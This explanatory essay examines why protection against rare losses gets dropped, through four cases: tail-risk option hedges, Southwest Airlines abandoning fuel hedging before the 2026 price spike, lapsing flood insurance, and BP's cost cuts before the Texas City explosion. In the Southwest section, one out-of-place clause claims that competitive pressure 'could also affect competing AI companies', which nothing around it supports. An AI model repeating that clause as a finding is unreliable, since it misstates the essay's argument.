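One River, an investment firm that sells this kind of protection, goes further than Universa. In an October 2025 paper, Patrick Kazley argues that a well-built hedge makes money on average by itself. As Alpha Architect explains, a put combines a bet on turbulence with a bet against shares, and Kazley attributes most or all of its long-run loss to the bet against shares. He adds enough shares to cancel that bet and finds that what remains earned a positive return over about forty years.

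Deciding how many shares to add is difficult because puts gain so much in a crash that including those days makes their bet against shares look larger than it usually is. Kazley limits the influence of the most extreme days, so his result depends partly on how he treats the events the hedge is for. His returns are also hypothetical and leave out fees.

Kazley's result is consistent with the finding that puts lose money when held alone. It is harder to reconcile with Dew-Becker and Giglio, who also adjusted for market exposure but found no such gain. The two studies examine different options and adjust for market exposure differently. Before relying on Kazley's positive return, an investor would need evidence that it remains positive after trading costs.

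Kazley's objection to comparing hedged shares with unhedged shares is stronger. The hedged portfolio carries less risk, so it should earn less in good times. One remedy is to hold more shares alongside the hedge until the two portfolios carry the same risk. MSCI's simulation made a similar comparison by reducing the shares in the unhedged portfolio instead, and simple puts still did worse.

### The falls of 2020, 2022 and 2025

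Three recent market falls fit the distinction between fast and slow protection well. The table's 2020 figure for tail hedges is calculated from Universa's comparison, and the 2022 figure is for a simple strategy of buying puts.

| Period | Tail hedges | Trend following |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden crash, March 2020 | About +18% | Roughly flat |
| Slow decline, January to September 2022 | +3.9% | +35.6% |
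| Tariff shock, April 2025 | +1.6% | −4.0% |

Shares fell a long way in 2022, but too gradually for most tail hedges to pay much. *Being Right is Not Enough*, a study by AQR, had found that buying one-month options is consistently profitable only when the rise in volatility is in the top tenth of cases.

The 2025 figures for tail hedges come from Hedgeweek's *Equity hedge strategies gain while macro funds slip amid historic April volatility*. Those for a group of mostly trend-following funds, which had lost 12.5% over twelve months, come from UBS (2025). Hedgeweek's *Black swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator* reports that an investor in Universa told Reuters the firm had made 100% on its capital in April 2025. If that capital was 0.5% of the value of the protected shares, as in Yarckin's example, the gain was also about 0.5% of their value.

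### Leaving on price and coming back after the crash

Investors who left around 2012 had decades of evidence that puts were overpriced, and they had alternatives. Their decision was therefore defensible, even though a crash came in 2020. Dew-Becker and Giglio's results suggest that the overpricing was already disappearing when they left, but nobody could have been sure of that then.

Many of those investors, however, said they left because they believed central banks would prevent another crash, especially after the head of the European Central Bank promised in 2012 to do whatever it took to save the euro. Such a promise can reduce the risk of a crash, so their belief was more than complacency after a few quiet years. But the promise offered little protection against a shock from outside the financial system, such as a pandemic.

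The rise in demand for protection after the 2020 crash is harder to defend. Protection had been unusually cheap for about six years before the crash, according to Neuberger Berman, an investment manager that also sells an alternative to tail hedging. Afterwards it became expensive, and demand rose to its highest level in more than a decade. MSCI calculated in April 2020 that put prices implied a one-in-six chance of a further 20% fall within three months, about five times the figure at the start of the year. Investors who care mainly about price should buy less when it rises, so this pattern looks more like a reaction to the last crash, although some of the new buyers may have had good reason to think the danger had increased.

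The price of protection has since fallen. Capstone, an investment firm that trades volatility, finds in *The curious case of the missing volatility risk premium* that the short-term volatility premium on the S&P 500 has averaged zero since the pandemic turmoil. If that lasts, price is a weaker reason to leave today than it was in 2012. Firms are still launching new hedges. Knab (2026) reported in *Cem Karsan's Kai launches KaiConvex funds with former QVR managers* that Kai Asset Management planned to open two funds on 1 December 2026, less than six months after share prices had reached record highs.

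## Southwest Airlines ends fuel hedging before the 2026 price shock

Pension funds buy put options to protect against falling share prices, and airlines can buy call options to protect against rising fuel prices. A call option gives the airline the right to buy at a fixed price, called the strike price. Southwest Airlines hedged its fuel costs for decades. In March 2025 it became the last major American airline to stop hedging, and within months it had sold its remaining contracts. Less than a year later, war with Iran sent the price of jet fuel sharply higher.

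### How an airline caps its fuel cost

Southwest Airlines (2025) reported in its first-quarter results that the premiums for its 2026 contracts were $135 million. The contracts covered up to 945 million gallons, so they cost about 14 cents a gallon, or $6 per 42-gallon barrel.

Suppose the strike price was $90 a barrel (an invented figure). If oil averages $70, the options expire worthless and the airline loses the $6 premium. If oil averages $120, the options pay $30 and the airline gains $24 after the premium. The airline never pays more than $96 a barrel, including the premium, and still benefits when prices fall.

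Other hedges avoid the premium but carry more risk. In a swap, the airline agrees on a fixed price and owes money if the market price falls below it. In a collar, the airline pays for its call option by selling a put option, so it can also owe money if prices fall. Hydrocarbon Processing's *U.S. airlines no longer hedge fuel costs* reports that U.S. carriers had lost money on swaps in the past.

Southwest had used swaps and collars as well as options, but by March 2025 it held only options, according to Southwest Airlines' *FORM 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly regulatory filing. Some of these provided "catastrophic" protection against prices far above their historical average. The contracts were tied to the price of Brent crude oil, so they did not protect against a rise in the crack spread, the gap between crude and refined fuel prices.

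### What the hedge earned and what it cost

Hedging saved Southwest $3.5 billion in the ten years to 2008, according to a Bloomberg figure that Kawa cites in *Southwest's cost-cutting spree now includes a big gamble on oil prices*. Sherwood News' *Southwest stopped fuel hedging a year ago. Whoops* puts the savings at $1.3 billion in 2008 alone and $1.2 billion in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up oil prices.

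In calmer years, Southwest paid more in hedging premiums than it gained from the hedges. Southwest Airlines (2026) reported $148 million of premiums and $86 million of gains for 2024, a net cost of $62 million, and $145 million of premiums with no gains for 2025. The 2024 premiums were only 2.5% of that year's $5.8 billion fuel bill, but they equalled nearly half of the airline's $321 million operating income.

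Chief executive Bob Jordan explained the decision to investors on 11 March 2025, saying that hedging had not benefited the company over the past ten to fifteen years, "with the exception of a couple of positive years" (transcript in *Southwest Airlines at J.P. Morgan Conference*, 2025). He added that volatile markets had made premiums much more expensive, and that hedging had cost about $150 million in the previous year. That figure excludes the $86 million of gains.

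Jordan's choice of period also affects whether the hedge appears worthwhile. The 15 years before 2025 include the 2022 payout but not the one in 2008. The $1.2 billion saved in 2022 averages $80 million a year over 2010 to 2024, well short of a $150 million annual premium. If the period starts in 2008, the two large payouts average $147 million a year, and the hedge roughly breaks even.

This comparison is crude because it leaves out smaller gains and any losses on swaps and collars, and it applies a recent premium to years when premiums were probably lower. Sherwood News also does not say whether the savings it reports are net of premiums. Still, the record does not show that the hedge was clearly either a waste of money or a bargain.

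### Cost cutting and pressure from Elliott

Elliott Investment Management, an activist investor, campaigned for changes at Southwest in 2024 and forced a shake-up of its board. In February 2025 Southwest agreed to raise the limit on Elliott's economic exposure from 14.9% to 19.9% of the company's shares. Southwest also announced that month that it would cut about 1,750 jobs.

Jordan announced the end of hedging in a list of cost savings, alongside cheaper airport space and technology. In the same presentation he introduced bag fees and sped up $1.5 billion of share buybacks. An analyst in the audience said that a very large shareholder was pushing for more buybacks.

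Kawa lists the decision among the cost cuts that followed Elliott's campaign, but does not report that Elliott asked for hedging to end. The campaign may therefore have mattered mostly by making every recurring cost harder to defend. It also helps explain the timing. Management was looking for savings, and it ended the hedging even though the hedge had paid out $1.2 billion only three years earlier.

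Southwest also reduced its cash, its other cushion against a fuel shock. It had $8.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March 2025 but only $3.2 billion in cash at the end of the year, after spending $2.6 billion on buybacks and retiring $3.3 billion of debt and leases. Unlike repaying debt, buying back shares does not make an airline safer, and the buybacks cost about eighteen times as much as that year's hedging premiums.

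### The only airline paying the premium

American, United and Delta had stopped hedging about ten years earlier, according to Sherwood News. JetBlue stopped in 2021, and Alaska Air suspended its programme in 2024. By then some analysts found Southwest's hedging odd. Jamie Baker of JPMorgan Chase, quoted in Aviacionline's *Todo cambia*, said he still did not understand why Southwest had kept hedging for so long.

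A hedge looks worse when no competitor has one. In the first quarter of 2025, premiums added 7 cents to Southwest's fuel cost of $2.49 a gallon. If every airline had bought the same protection, they would all have paid the extra 7 cents. Because only Southwest hedged, its fuel costs looked worse than other airlines' in every calm year, even if the hedge was fairly priced.

A hedged airline does better than its unhedged rivals when fuel prices jump, as Southwest did in the first half of 2022. But its executives may first have to do worse than those rivals for many years, whereas executives without a hedge can point out during a spike that their rivals face the same bill. In March 2026, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, responded to the new spike by saying that "no one hedges anymore". This pressure can lead a company to drop protection even if its managers judge the risk correctly, and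 it could also affect competing AI companies.

Following the competition can be sensible, though, because an airline has less need for a hedge once its rivals have given theirs up. When most airlines are unhedged, higher fuel prices push up fares across the industry, which covers part of the cost. Ravi Shanker, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told Hydrocarbon Processing that he expected U.S. airlines to stay unhedged and pass their costs on to passengers if high prices lasted.

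Comparison with rivals clearly shaped Southwest's plan as a whole. Jordan blamed the airline's shrinking margins partly on costs, compared those margins with those of "better performing peers", and presented the plan's other changes as proven elsewhere in the industry. But he did not mention competitors' hedging when he explained the decision to end Southwest's. Comparison with rivals also cannot explain why hedging ended in 2025 in particular, since Southwest kept hedging for about a decade after its largest competitors stopped.

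American airlines also had a long period of fairly stable fuel prices and plentiful domestic supply, which made hedging seem less urgent, according to Quartz. Air France-KLM in Europe and Cathay Pacific in Asia still hedge.

### How much protection remained

Southwest's April 2025 results gave a "maximum fuel hedged percentage" of 43% for 2026. The airline then sold its hedging contracts, so later reports correctly described it as unhedged.

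In March, Jordan said only that the company would buy no new hedges and would sell the existing ones if the market offered a good opportunity. In its second-quarter results, Southwest Airlines (2025) reported that it had terminated its remaining contracts, which ran through 2027, for about $40 million. It had no fuel hedges left on 30 June 2025.

The contracts were worth $92 million on 31 March and $54 million on 15 April, and Southwest sold them after their value had fallen by more than half. It had already paid about $249 million in premiums for them, so selling saved it no further premiums. Accounting rules required Southwest to spread the remaining cost over the periods that the contracts would have covered. Southwest Airlines' *FORM 10-Q* (2026) shows that in the second quarter of 2026, with fuel prices far above those of a year earlier, the company still recorded $29 million of expense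 for contracts it no longer owned.

Ending the programme and selling the contracts were separate decisions. The first saved perhaps $150 million a year, and the company gave a reason for it. Selling the contracts brought in $40 million once, about 0.1% of a year's revenue, and left the airline without some protection it would otherwise have had for two and a half years. A company that valued protection against an extreme price rise had little reason to sell, even at the market price, which was presumably fair.

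### The 2026 fuel bill

The United States and Israel struck Iran in February 2026, and the conflict disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil exports from the Persian Gulf. By March, American jet fuel prices had risen 87% since the start of the year, and Southwest's costs rose too. The third-quarter figures and the fourth-quarter assumption come from Xinhua's *High fuel costs squeeze major U.S. airlines' profits despite strong revenues* (2026).

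| Quarter of 2026 | Fuel cost per gallon | Increase in fuel bill from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.73 | $107 million |
| Second | $3.92 | $889 million |
| Third | $3.92 | $821 million |
| Fourth (company's assumption) | $4.55 | Not yet reported |

In its second-quarter results, Southwest Airlines (2026) calculated that the extra fuel expense reduced adjusted earnings by $1.17 a share, more than the 94 cents it earned. Yet its adjusted operating margin rose from 3.4% to 6.7%, because revenue grew faster than costs. Higher fares explain some of that growth, which supports Shanker's argument. Much of the rest came from the new bag fees and seat charges, which Southwest had planned before the war.

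Higher revenue only partly protected Southwest. In January it forecast adjusted earnings of at least $4 a share for 2026. In July it changed the forecast to a range of $3.25 to $4.25, and in October it cut the forecast sharply because of fuel costs, according to KSL's *Southwest Airlines cuts profit forecast as fuel costs overshadow turnaround gains*. Weaker airlines did worse, and Sherwood News reports that the shock hurt low-cost carriers most and led Spirit to shut down.

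### What a kept hedge could have saved

Southwest's filings do not give the contracts' strike prices, so they cannot support a reliable estimate of what the contracts would have paid. Southwest warned in its April 2025 results that the strike prices could be "materially higher than the current market prices". The low sale price also suggests this. Southwest received only about 2 cents per gallon covered, so buyers must have thought a payout unlikely.

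In the same results, the company estimated its fuel cost for the second quarter of 2025 at different oil prices, including any hedge payouts. Each $10 rise in crude added roughly 30 cents a gallon up to $90 a barrel, but the rise from $90 to $100 added only 20 cents. That would fit hedging contracts that started to pay out at around $90. However, the company rounded these estimates, and the 2026 contracts may have had different strike prices.

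The filings suggest that hedging would have saved Southwest at most roughly $380 million in the second quarter, less than half of the $889 million increase in fuel costs. This estimate assumes that the contracts covered 43% of consumption, began paying at the previous year's prices, and rose in step with jet fuel. The actual saving would probably have been much smaller, and could have been zero.

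The contracts for 2026 covered up to 22.5 million barrels, or about 5.6 million a quarter if Southwest had spread them evenly. At that rate, they would have paid about $56 million a quarter for every $10 by which crude exceeded the strike price. Crude would have had to average about $80 above the strike price to cover half of the second-quarter increase, but only about $2 above it over the year to match the $40 million sale price. Keeping the contracts could therefore easily have been worth more than selling them, without changing the airline's results for the year very much.

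### A frequent risk that runs in both directions

Sherwood News' "Whoops" headline reflects outcome bias, because it relies on the war that followed the decision. Ending the programme was defensible in March 2025, when the hedge looked close to break-even over the long term, premiums had risen, and competitors' fares offered some protection. Jordan's public explanation was weaker than this case, because it drew on a period that left out 2008 and gave no estimate of how often prices might jump in future.

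Fuel hedging pays off more often than most protection against catastrophe. Fuel prices jumped in 2008, 2022 and 2026, three times in nineteen years. An airline can therefore learn something useful from a fifteen-year record about whether its hedge is worth buying, whereas fifteen quiet years are very little evidence about a disaster expected once in fifty years. An airline can also survive a mistake about fuel and correct it before the next spike.

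When fuel prices fall, an airline locked into a swap pays more than its rivals. Prices often fall when the economy weakens and fewer people fly, so cheaper fuel partly makes up for lost ticket sales. Jordan said this happened in early 2025, when fuel prices dropped "in tandem with the revenue environment". Southwest would have lost that benefit with a swap but kept it, less the premium, with a call option.

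The investors who returned to crash protection after March 2020 bought it when it had become expensive. Southwest has not resumed hedging since the 2026 fuel price shock, and it confirmed in its second-quarter filing that year that it does not intend to buy more fuel hedges.

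## Why households let flood insurance lapse

Many homeowners drop flood insurance within a few years of buying it, even though they bear much of the loss themselves if their house floods. Unlike Southwest's managers, they have no investor pressing for savings and no rivals who pay no premiums. Most American flood insurance comes from the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), which the federal government created in 1968 because private insurers considered floods uninsurable. Each policy lasts one year, so homeowners must decide every year whether to renew. The average premium was $593 in 2010.

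### How long new policies last

*Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) was the first study to measure how long people keep NFIP policies. It uses the programme's nationwide records from 2001 to 2009, which give each new policy its own identification number, to count how many times the holder renewed it. The table follows the 841,000 policies that began in 2001. Its last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

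| Years after purchase | Policies still in force | Lost that year, as a share of those remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 49% | 32% |
| 3 | 39% | 21% |
| 4 | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 29% | 12% |
| 6 | 25% | 14% |
| 7 | 22% | 12% |
| 8 | 20% | 11% |

Half of the flood insurance policies that began in 2001 had lapsed after two years. For policies that began between 2001 and 2006, the median time before lapsing was two to four years. Hurricane Katrina led many people to buy policies, and the total number grew by 14.3% in 2006. But only 48% of the policies bought that year remained after three years, compared with 53% of those bought in 2005.

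These figures overstate how many households gave up protection. A policy also disappears from the records when its owner sells the house or switches to another company that sells the same government insurance, and these cases look the same as cancellations in the data. Because the figures track new policies, they also give little weight to long-term customers. Close to 30% of the policies held in 2012 were more than six years old, according to an analysis in Resources.

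### Moving house

In census surveys from the same period, 15.6% of Americans had lived somewhere else a year earlier. That probably overstates how often policyholders moved, because it includes renters. If 15.6% of policyholders had moved each year and everyone else had renewed, 71% of the 2001 policies would have survived two years, 51% four years and 26% eight years. The actual figures were 49%, 33% and 20%.

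From the fourth year onward, policies lapsed at a yearly rate no higher than the national moving rate. Moving could therefore explain much of the decline over eight years, but not why so many policies lapsed in the first three.

This timing is some evidence against the idea that each quiet year makes homeowners more confident, because growing confidence should make cancellations more common as quiet years accumulate. The idea could still be right, since the people most inclined to cancel would leave first and the more committed ones would remain.

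Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found in claims records that people who made a small claim in their first year kept their flood insurance longer than people who made none. Those with very large claims kept it for less time, perhaps because the flood had driven them from their homes or because they thought another flood was unlikely for many years.

### Mortgage rules that lenders do not enforce

Homeowners with federally backed mortgages must have flood insurance if they live where the yearly chance of a flood is at least 1%. Lenders check for it when they make the loan but may not check that the borrower renews. They also often sell the loan to banks in regions where few people think about floods. After a flood in northern Vermont in 1998, federal officials found that 84% of the affected homeowners in flood-prone areas had no insurance, even though 45% of them were supposed to have it.

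Weak enforcement of the rule lets people drop their policies, but it doesn't explain why they want to. In the 2001–2009 data, policies disappeared about as fast outside the high-risk areas, where the rule does not apply, as inside them.

In the 2012 data, by contrast, just under 35% of policies in inland high-risk areas were more than six years old, compared with about 23% in the lowest-risk areas. *Resources* suggests that both the rule and the higher risk encourage people to stay insured.

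### Price

Premiums hardly rose before and during the tenure study, so price increases cannot explain why 27% of the 2001 policies ended within a year. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) reports average increases after inflation of 0.6% to 1.5% a year between 1996 and 2005, depending on the age of the building. Older studies reviewed in the National Academies' *The Insurance Purchase Decision* mostly found that a 1% price rise reduces the number of policies by 0.06% to 0.38%. By those estimates, a 1.5% rise would reduce the number of policies by at most about 0.6%.

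Risk Rating 2.0, a recent reform, provides a better test of how price affects uptake. Since October 2021 the NFIP has based new customers' premiums on the estimated risk to their own property. Existing customers have been moving towards the same rates since April 2022, with increases for most capped at 18% a year. *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake* (Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky, 2025) compared postal areas facing large increases with those where the typical premium would eventually rise by 8% or less. The table shows the difference in the number of policies by October 2024.

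| Eventual rise in the typical premium | New policies | Existing policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8% to 34% | −11% | −5% |
| 34% to 94% | −24% | −9% |
| More than 94% | −39% | −13% |

Price clearly matters, especially to poorer households. Where premiums were due to rise most, new policies fell by 60% in the poorest areas and 32% in the richest. But existing customers reacted much less than new ones, partly because of the cap on premium increases. Some households that left the NFIP may have switched to private insurance. The program lost 224,000 residential policies between December 2021 and December 2023, while private insurers gained 75,000.

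A household can also drop flood insurance because it was too expensive from the start. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues note that some families have to choose between flood insurance and health insurance or new tyres. According to Gallagher, most homeowners paid 30% to 40% more than their expected flood losses, so someone who could afford to repair the damage might reasonably go without insurance. That argument is weaker where the flood risk is highest. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* finds that fewer than 60% of homeowners there buy flood insurance, even though premiums are only two-thirds of what it costs to insure them.

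### The jump after a flood

Gallagher mainly studied how floods affect take-up, which he measured as policies per resident. He compared take-up in each community before and after floods that led the president to declare a disaster, allowing for trends in each state. The NFIP doesn't raise a household's premium because it has been flooded, so price changes cannot explain the results.

Flood insurance take-up was steady before a flood, rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above its earlier level, so a community that had 100 policies before the flood would have had 109. Take-up then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. We would expect this rise and fall if people give too much weight to recent events.

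Television news seems to have led some homeowners to buy flood insurance. In communities that escaped the flood but shared a television market with the flooded area, take-up rose by about 3%. The increase was the same in distant communities as in nearby ones, and no larger in communities whose flood history resembled that of the flooded area. Homeowners apparently responded to the news without considering how relevant it was to their own risk.

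Gallagher tested whether careful learning from the full record could produce this pattern. In a standard Bayesian model, someone who knows of S floods in t years estimates the yearly chance of a flood as

(S + α) / (t + α + β),

where α and β describe what they believed at the start. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years (an invented example), and ignore the starting beliefs. The estimate is 10%, and a flood in the next year raises it only to 6/51, or 11.8%.

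Now suppose residents give each past year, flooded or quiet, a weight of 0.9ᵏ, where k is how many years ago it was. Their 50-year record then counts as only about ten years. If their estimate was again 10%, a new flood raises it to 19%, and one quiet year then lowers it to 17%. Gallagher found that models with this kind of discounting could match the jump and the decline in take-up, while the model that weighted all years equally could not.

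In an article for a general audience, Gallagher (2014) wrote that homeowners seem less able to use information from many years ago, even though official risk maps summarize it for them. But the model can produce a similar jump and decline in take-up without anyone forgetting, if residents know only about floods since they arrived and about 5.5% of the population is replaced each year. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Take-up fell faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but counties with more migration did not respond more strongly to floods.

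A 9% rise that fades over nine years is also too small to explain why 80% of the 2001 policies disappeared within eight. Gallagher had data only on the total number of policies, which hides most of this turnover because new buyers replace most of the people who leave. His results are good evidence that memories of floods affect demand, but they don't explain most individual lapses.

### Choices learned from experience

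Laboratory experiments can test how people respond to rare events without the influence of moving, mortgages and household budgets. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice for real money.

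One of the choices resembles buying insurance. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled the outcomes. The table gives the share who chose the riskier option in this and three other problems.

| Safer option | Riskier option | After reading the odds | After sampling |
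|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Certain gain of 3 | 80% chance of gaining 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Certain gain of 3 | 10% chance of gaining 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 25% chance of gaining 3 | 2.5% chance of gaining 32 | 64% | 12% |

Students who sampled were less afraid of rare bad outcomes and less attracted by rare good ones. The typical student pressed the buttons only about 15 times before each choice, and on average 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Recent samples also seemed to matter more. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half 59%.

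Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that the students had mostly responded sensibly to unrepresentative samples. They reanalysed the data using prospect theory, a model in which people give small probabilities too much weight. The theory predicted only 27% of the choices made after sampling when they used the true probabilities, but 69% when they used the frequencies each student had actually seen. For students who had read the odds, it predicted 63%. When Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students, the students' estimates of the frequencies they had seen were very accurate.

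The original results support much of this reply. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected chose to risk it, but seven of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected gave up points to avoid it. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that some underweighting remains after allowing for sampling error.

Sampling error alone would be enough to mislead homeowners who rely on memory, since someone who spends ten years in a house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding will probably never see a flood there. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. A longer record of floods should help if small samples are the whole problem, but it may not be enough if people also give too little weight to rare events they know about, and homeowners can already consult flood maps.

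### Insurance that stays with the house

*Long-Term Property Insurance* (Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2010) proposed flood policies that last five, ten or twenty years and are attached to the property. A new owner would take over the policy at the same rate, so coverage would continue after a sale. The longer terms would also keep people insured as their memory of the last flood fades.

In a two-year example of the pricing, a disaster would cost 100 and has a 20% chance of happening in the first year. In the second year, the chance will be either 10% (with probability 0.4) or 30% (with probability 0.6). Separate one-year policies would cost 20 in the first year and then either 10 or 30. A two-year policy at a fixed price would cost 21 a year, the average of 20 and the expected second-year price of 22.

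If the risk turns out to be low, a customer could save 11 by cancelling and buying the cheaper one-year policy. To avoid losing such customers, the insurer charges a cancellation fee of 11, which offsets the saving. A customer who wants to stop paying for insurance can still cancel, but must pay the fee.

A longer contract might also change how people see the risk. Jaffee and colleagues cite research in which people found a 33% chance of a flood within 40 years much more threatening than a 1% chance next year, although the hazard is the same.

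Long-term contracts would require insurers to predict flood risk for decades in a changing climate, hold enough capital for the whole period and persuade regulators to allow prices that cover the risk. Poor households would still need help with the premiums. People who overreact to a flood could also lock themselves into more insurance than they need.

The NFIP does not appear to have tried multi-year contracts. The 2010 paper suggested a pilot, and Carrier Management reported that Kunreuther was still promoting the idea in 2013, along with loans for flood-proofing and vouchers for people on low incomes. Gourevitch and colleagues note that the programme's contracts still typically lasted one year between 2009 and 2024.

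Automatic renewal would be a simpler change, and there is evidence from car insurance that defaults have large effects. Around 1990, drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between a cheaper policy and one that gave them a full right to sue after an accident. According to the National Academies, about 20% of drivers chose the full right in New Jersey, where they had to ask for it, while 75% kept it in Pennsylvania, where it was the default.

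### From households to organizations

Jaffee and colleagues cite surveys of households, though they believe that businesses and public bodies neglect disasters in the same way. An organization with engineers or actuaries can consult accident records from a whole industry, which cover many more accidents than any one person remembers. It is also less likely to drop protection to pay for necessities. Evidence that homeowners misjudge the risk of floods is therefore weak evidence that a company's risk staff misjudge the risk of explosions.

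Expertise may not be enough to make people use statistics properly. Hertwig and colleagues cite research in which doctors made proper use of frequencies they had learned from their own patients, but not of frequencies they were given as numbers. Executives who approve a budget may similarly trust their own years without a disaster over a probability in a report from the risk department.

Staff turnover may matter even more. Gallagher's migration model requires only 5.5% of residents to be replaced each year, whereas an organization whose executives stay four years replaces about a quarter of them each year. Unless it keeps good records and new executives read them, few of the people in charge will know about the last disaster.

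Flood insurance ends unless the homeowner pays again, whereas a maintenance programme or a safety team often continues until somebody decides to cut it. A household can therefore lose its protection through inertia, which tends to preserve an organization's.

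## BP's Texas City refinery: budget cuts and misleading safety figures

Unlike insurance and financial hedges, which compensate for losses, maintenance of a refinery's pipes and instruments is meant to prevent them. The oil company Amoco and its successor BP cut maintenance spending for years at their refinery in Texas City, Texas. The refinery reported its lowest injury rate ever eight months before an explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses.

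The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. At the agency's urging, BP also appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel studied safety at all five of BP's American refineries but did not try to establish what caused the explosion.

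### How the tower overflowed

Operators were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The level indicator showed the liquid falling while it was actually rising, and the backup alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a stack that opened into the air. It shot out of the top and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

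A flare, which burns off escaping gas, would have made such a release much safer. In 1993 Amoco decided against a $400 million project that would have replaced all the refinery's open stacks, along with its sewers. In 2002 engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it big enough to serve this unit too. The refinery's manager chose the smaller pipe, which saved $150,000.

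### Who cut what

BP took over the refinery when it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998. The table lists the main cuts, and part of the cut in the second row is also counted in the first. Fixed costs, such as pay, training and routine maintenance, do not vary with output.

| Period | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1999 | Amoco, then BP | Fixed costs fell by 52% and maintenance spending by 41% |
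| 1999 | BP's group chief executive | Target of 25% off costs by 2001; Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23% in one year |
| 2005 budget | BP's refining leadership | Target of 25% off capital spending; the refinery's manager objected and won back less than half |

The head of one BP refinery considered the 1999 cost-cutting target unsafe after years of cuts and refused to meet it in full. Texas City cut inspection and maintenance staff, fire drills and training courses. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by $33 million, or 45%, in a year.

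Between 1998 and 2004, the training department for BP's sites in the area shrank from 28 people to eight, and its budget halved to $1.4 million. The department asked for simulators so that operators could practise emergencies, but did not get them. In 1999, BP merged two control-room jobs into one. On the day of the explosion, one operator was watching three units after working 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Managers knew the tower's level indicator was faulty but had postponed the repair until after the restart.

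The investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the cuts. BP's final report stressed that staff had not followed procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and pressure to keep producing had impaired safety. The Baker panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects to save costs. These findings are compatible, because the operators who skipped steps were tired, poorly trained and misled by a broken instrument, and executives can weaken safety without intending to.

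### The years before the explosion were not quiet

Accidents at Texas City had killed 23 workers in the 30 years before the explosion, three of them in 2004. In March 2004, a furnace pipe burst and started a fire that caused $30 million in damage. Oil, gas or other material escaped from the refinery's equipment 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004.

Managers also had many written warnings. In 2002 an internal study found "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". A follow-up that October attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. In November 2004 the refinery's leaders showed supervisors a slide entitled "Texas City is not a safe place to work". A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

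This record rules out the simplest explanation, that managers cut protection because nothing had gone wrong for years, but they may have been reassured because earlier vapour clouds had not exploded. Between 1994 and 2004, the drum and stack that failed in 2005 had eight serious incidents, six of which produced a vapour cloud at or near ground level. None of the clouds exploded, but that was little evidence of safety. If each had a one-in-ten chance of igniting (an invented figure), all six would disperse harmlessly 53% of the time. The clouds themselves were strong evidence of danger, yet Amoco and BP investigated only some of the incidents and left the stack in place.

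The refinery's process safety manager told colleagues in August 2004 that major accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent. The Baker panel also warned that time without such an accident can lead to complacency, and found signs of it at all five refineries.

Senior executives may also have had a more reassuring picture of the refinery than its staff did. The 2004 report to BP's chief executive on refining and marketing risks left out Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths. But this cannot excuse the heads of refining, who heard about the deaths, the refinery's poor condition and the effects of the budget cuts when they visited Houston in February 2005.

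Incentives also help explain what happened. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that cost measures made up 50% of the refinery's bonus formula and safety measures 10%. Plant managers also changed often, with nine between 1997 and the panel's review, including five between 2001 and 2003. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees just before the explosion reported that managers found it more acceptable to avoid maintenance costs because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

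The refinery's last manager before the explosion fits this pattern less well, since he commissioned that survey and argued against the 2005 cut. As at CalPERS, the people who wanted to keep the protection could not overrule the executives who controlled the money.

### Why the injury rate looked good

BP judged safety mainly by its recordable injury rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year. In 2003 and 2004 this was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus formula. The rate is a reasonable measure of personal safety, which concerns falls, burns, vehicle accidents and other harm that usually affects one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once.

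The two kinds of accident need different protection. A harness and careful work can prevent a fall, but they don't fix a corroded pipe or a faulty level indicator. The Baker panel believed that most accidents of both kinds result from poor management systems, but it concluded that a company can still manage personal safety well and process safety badly.

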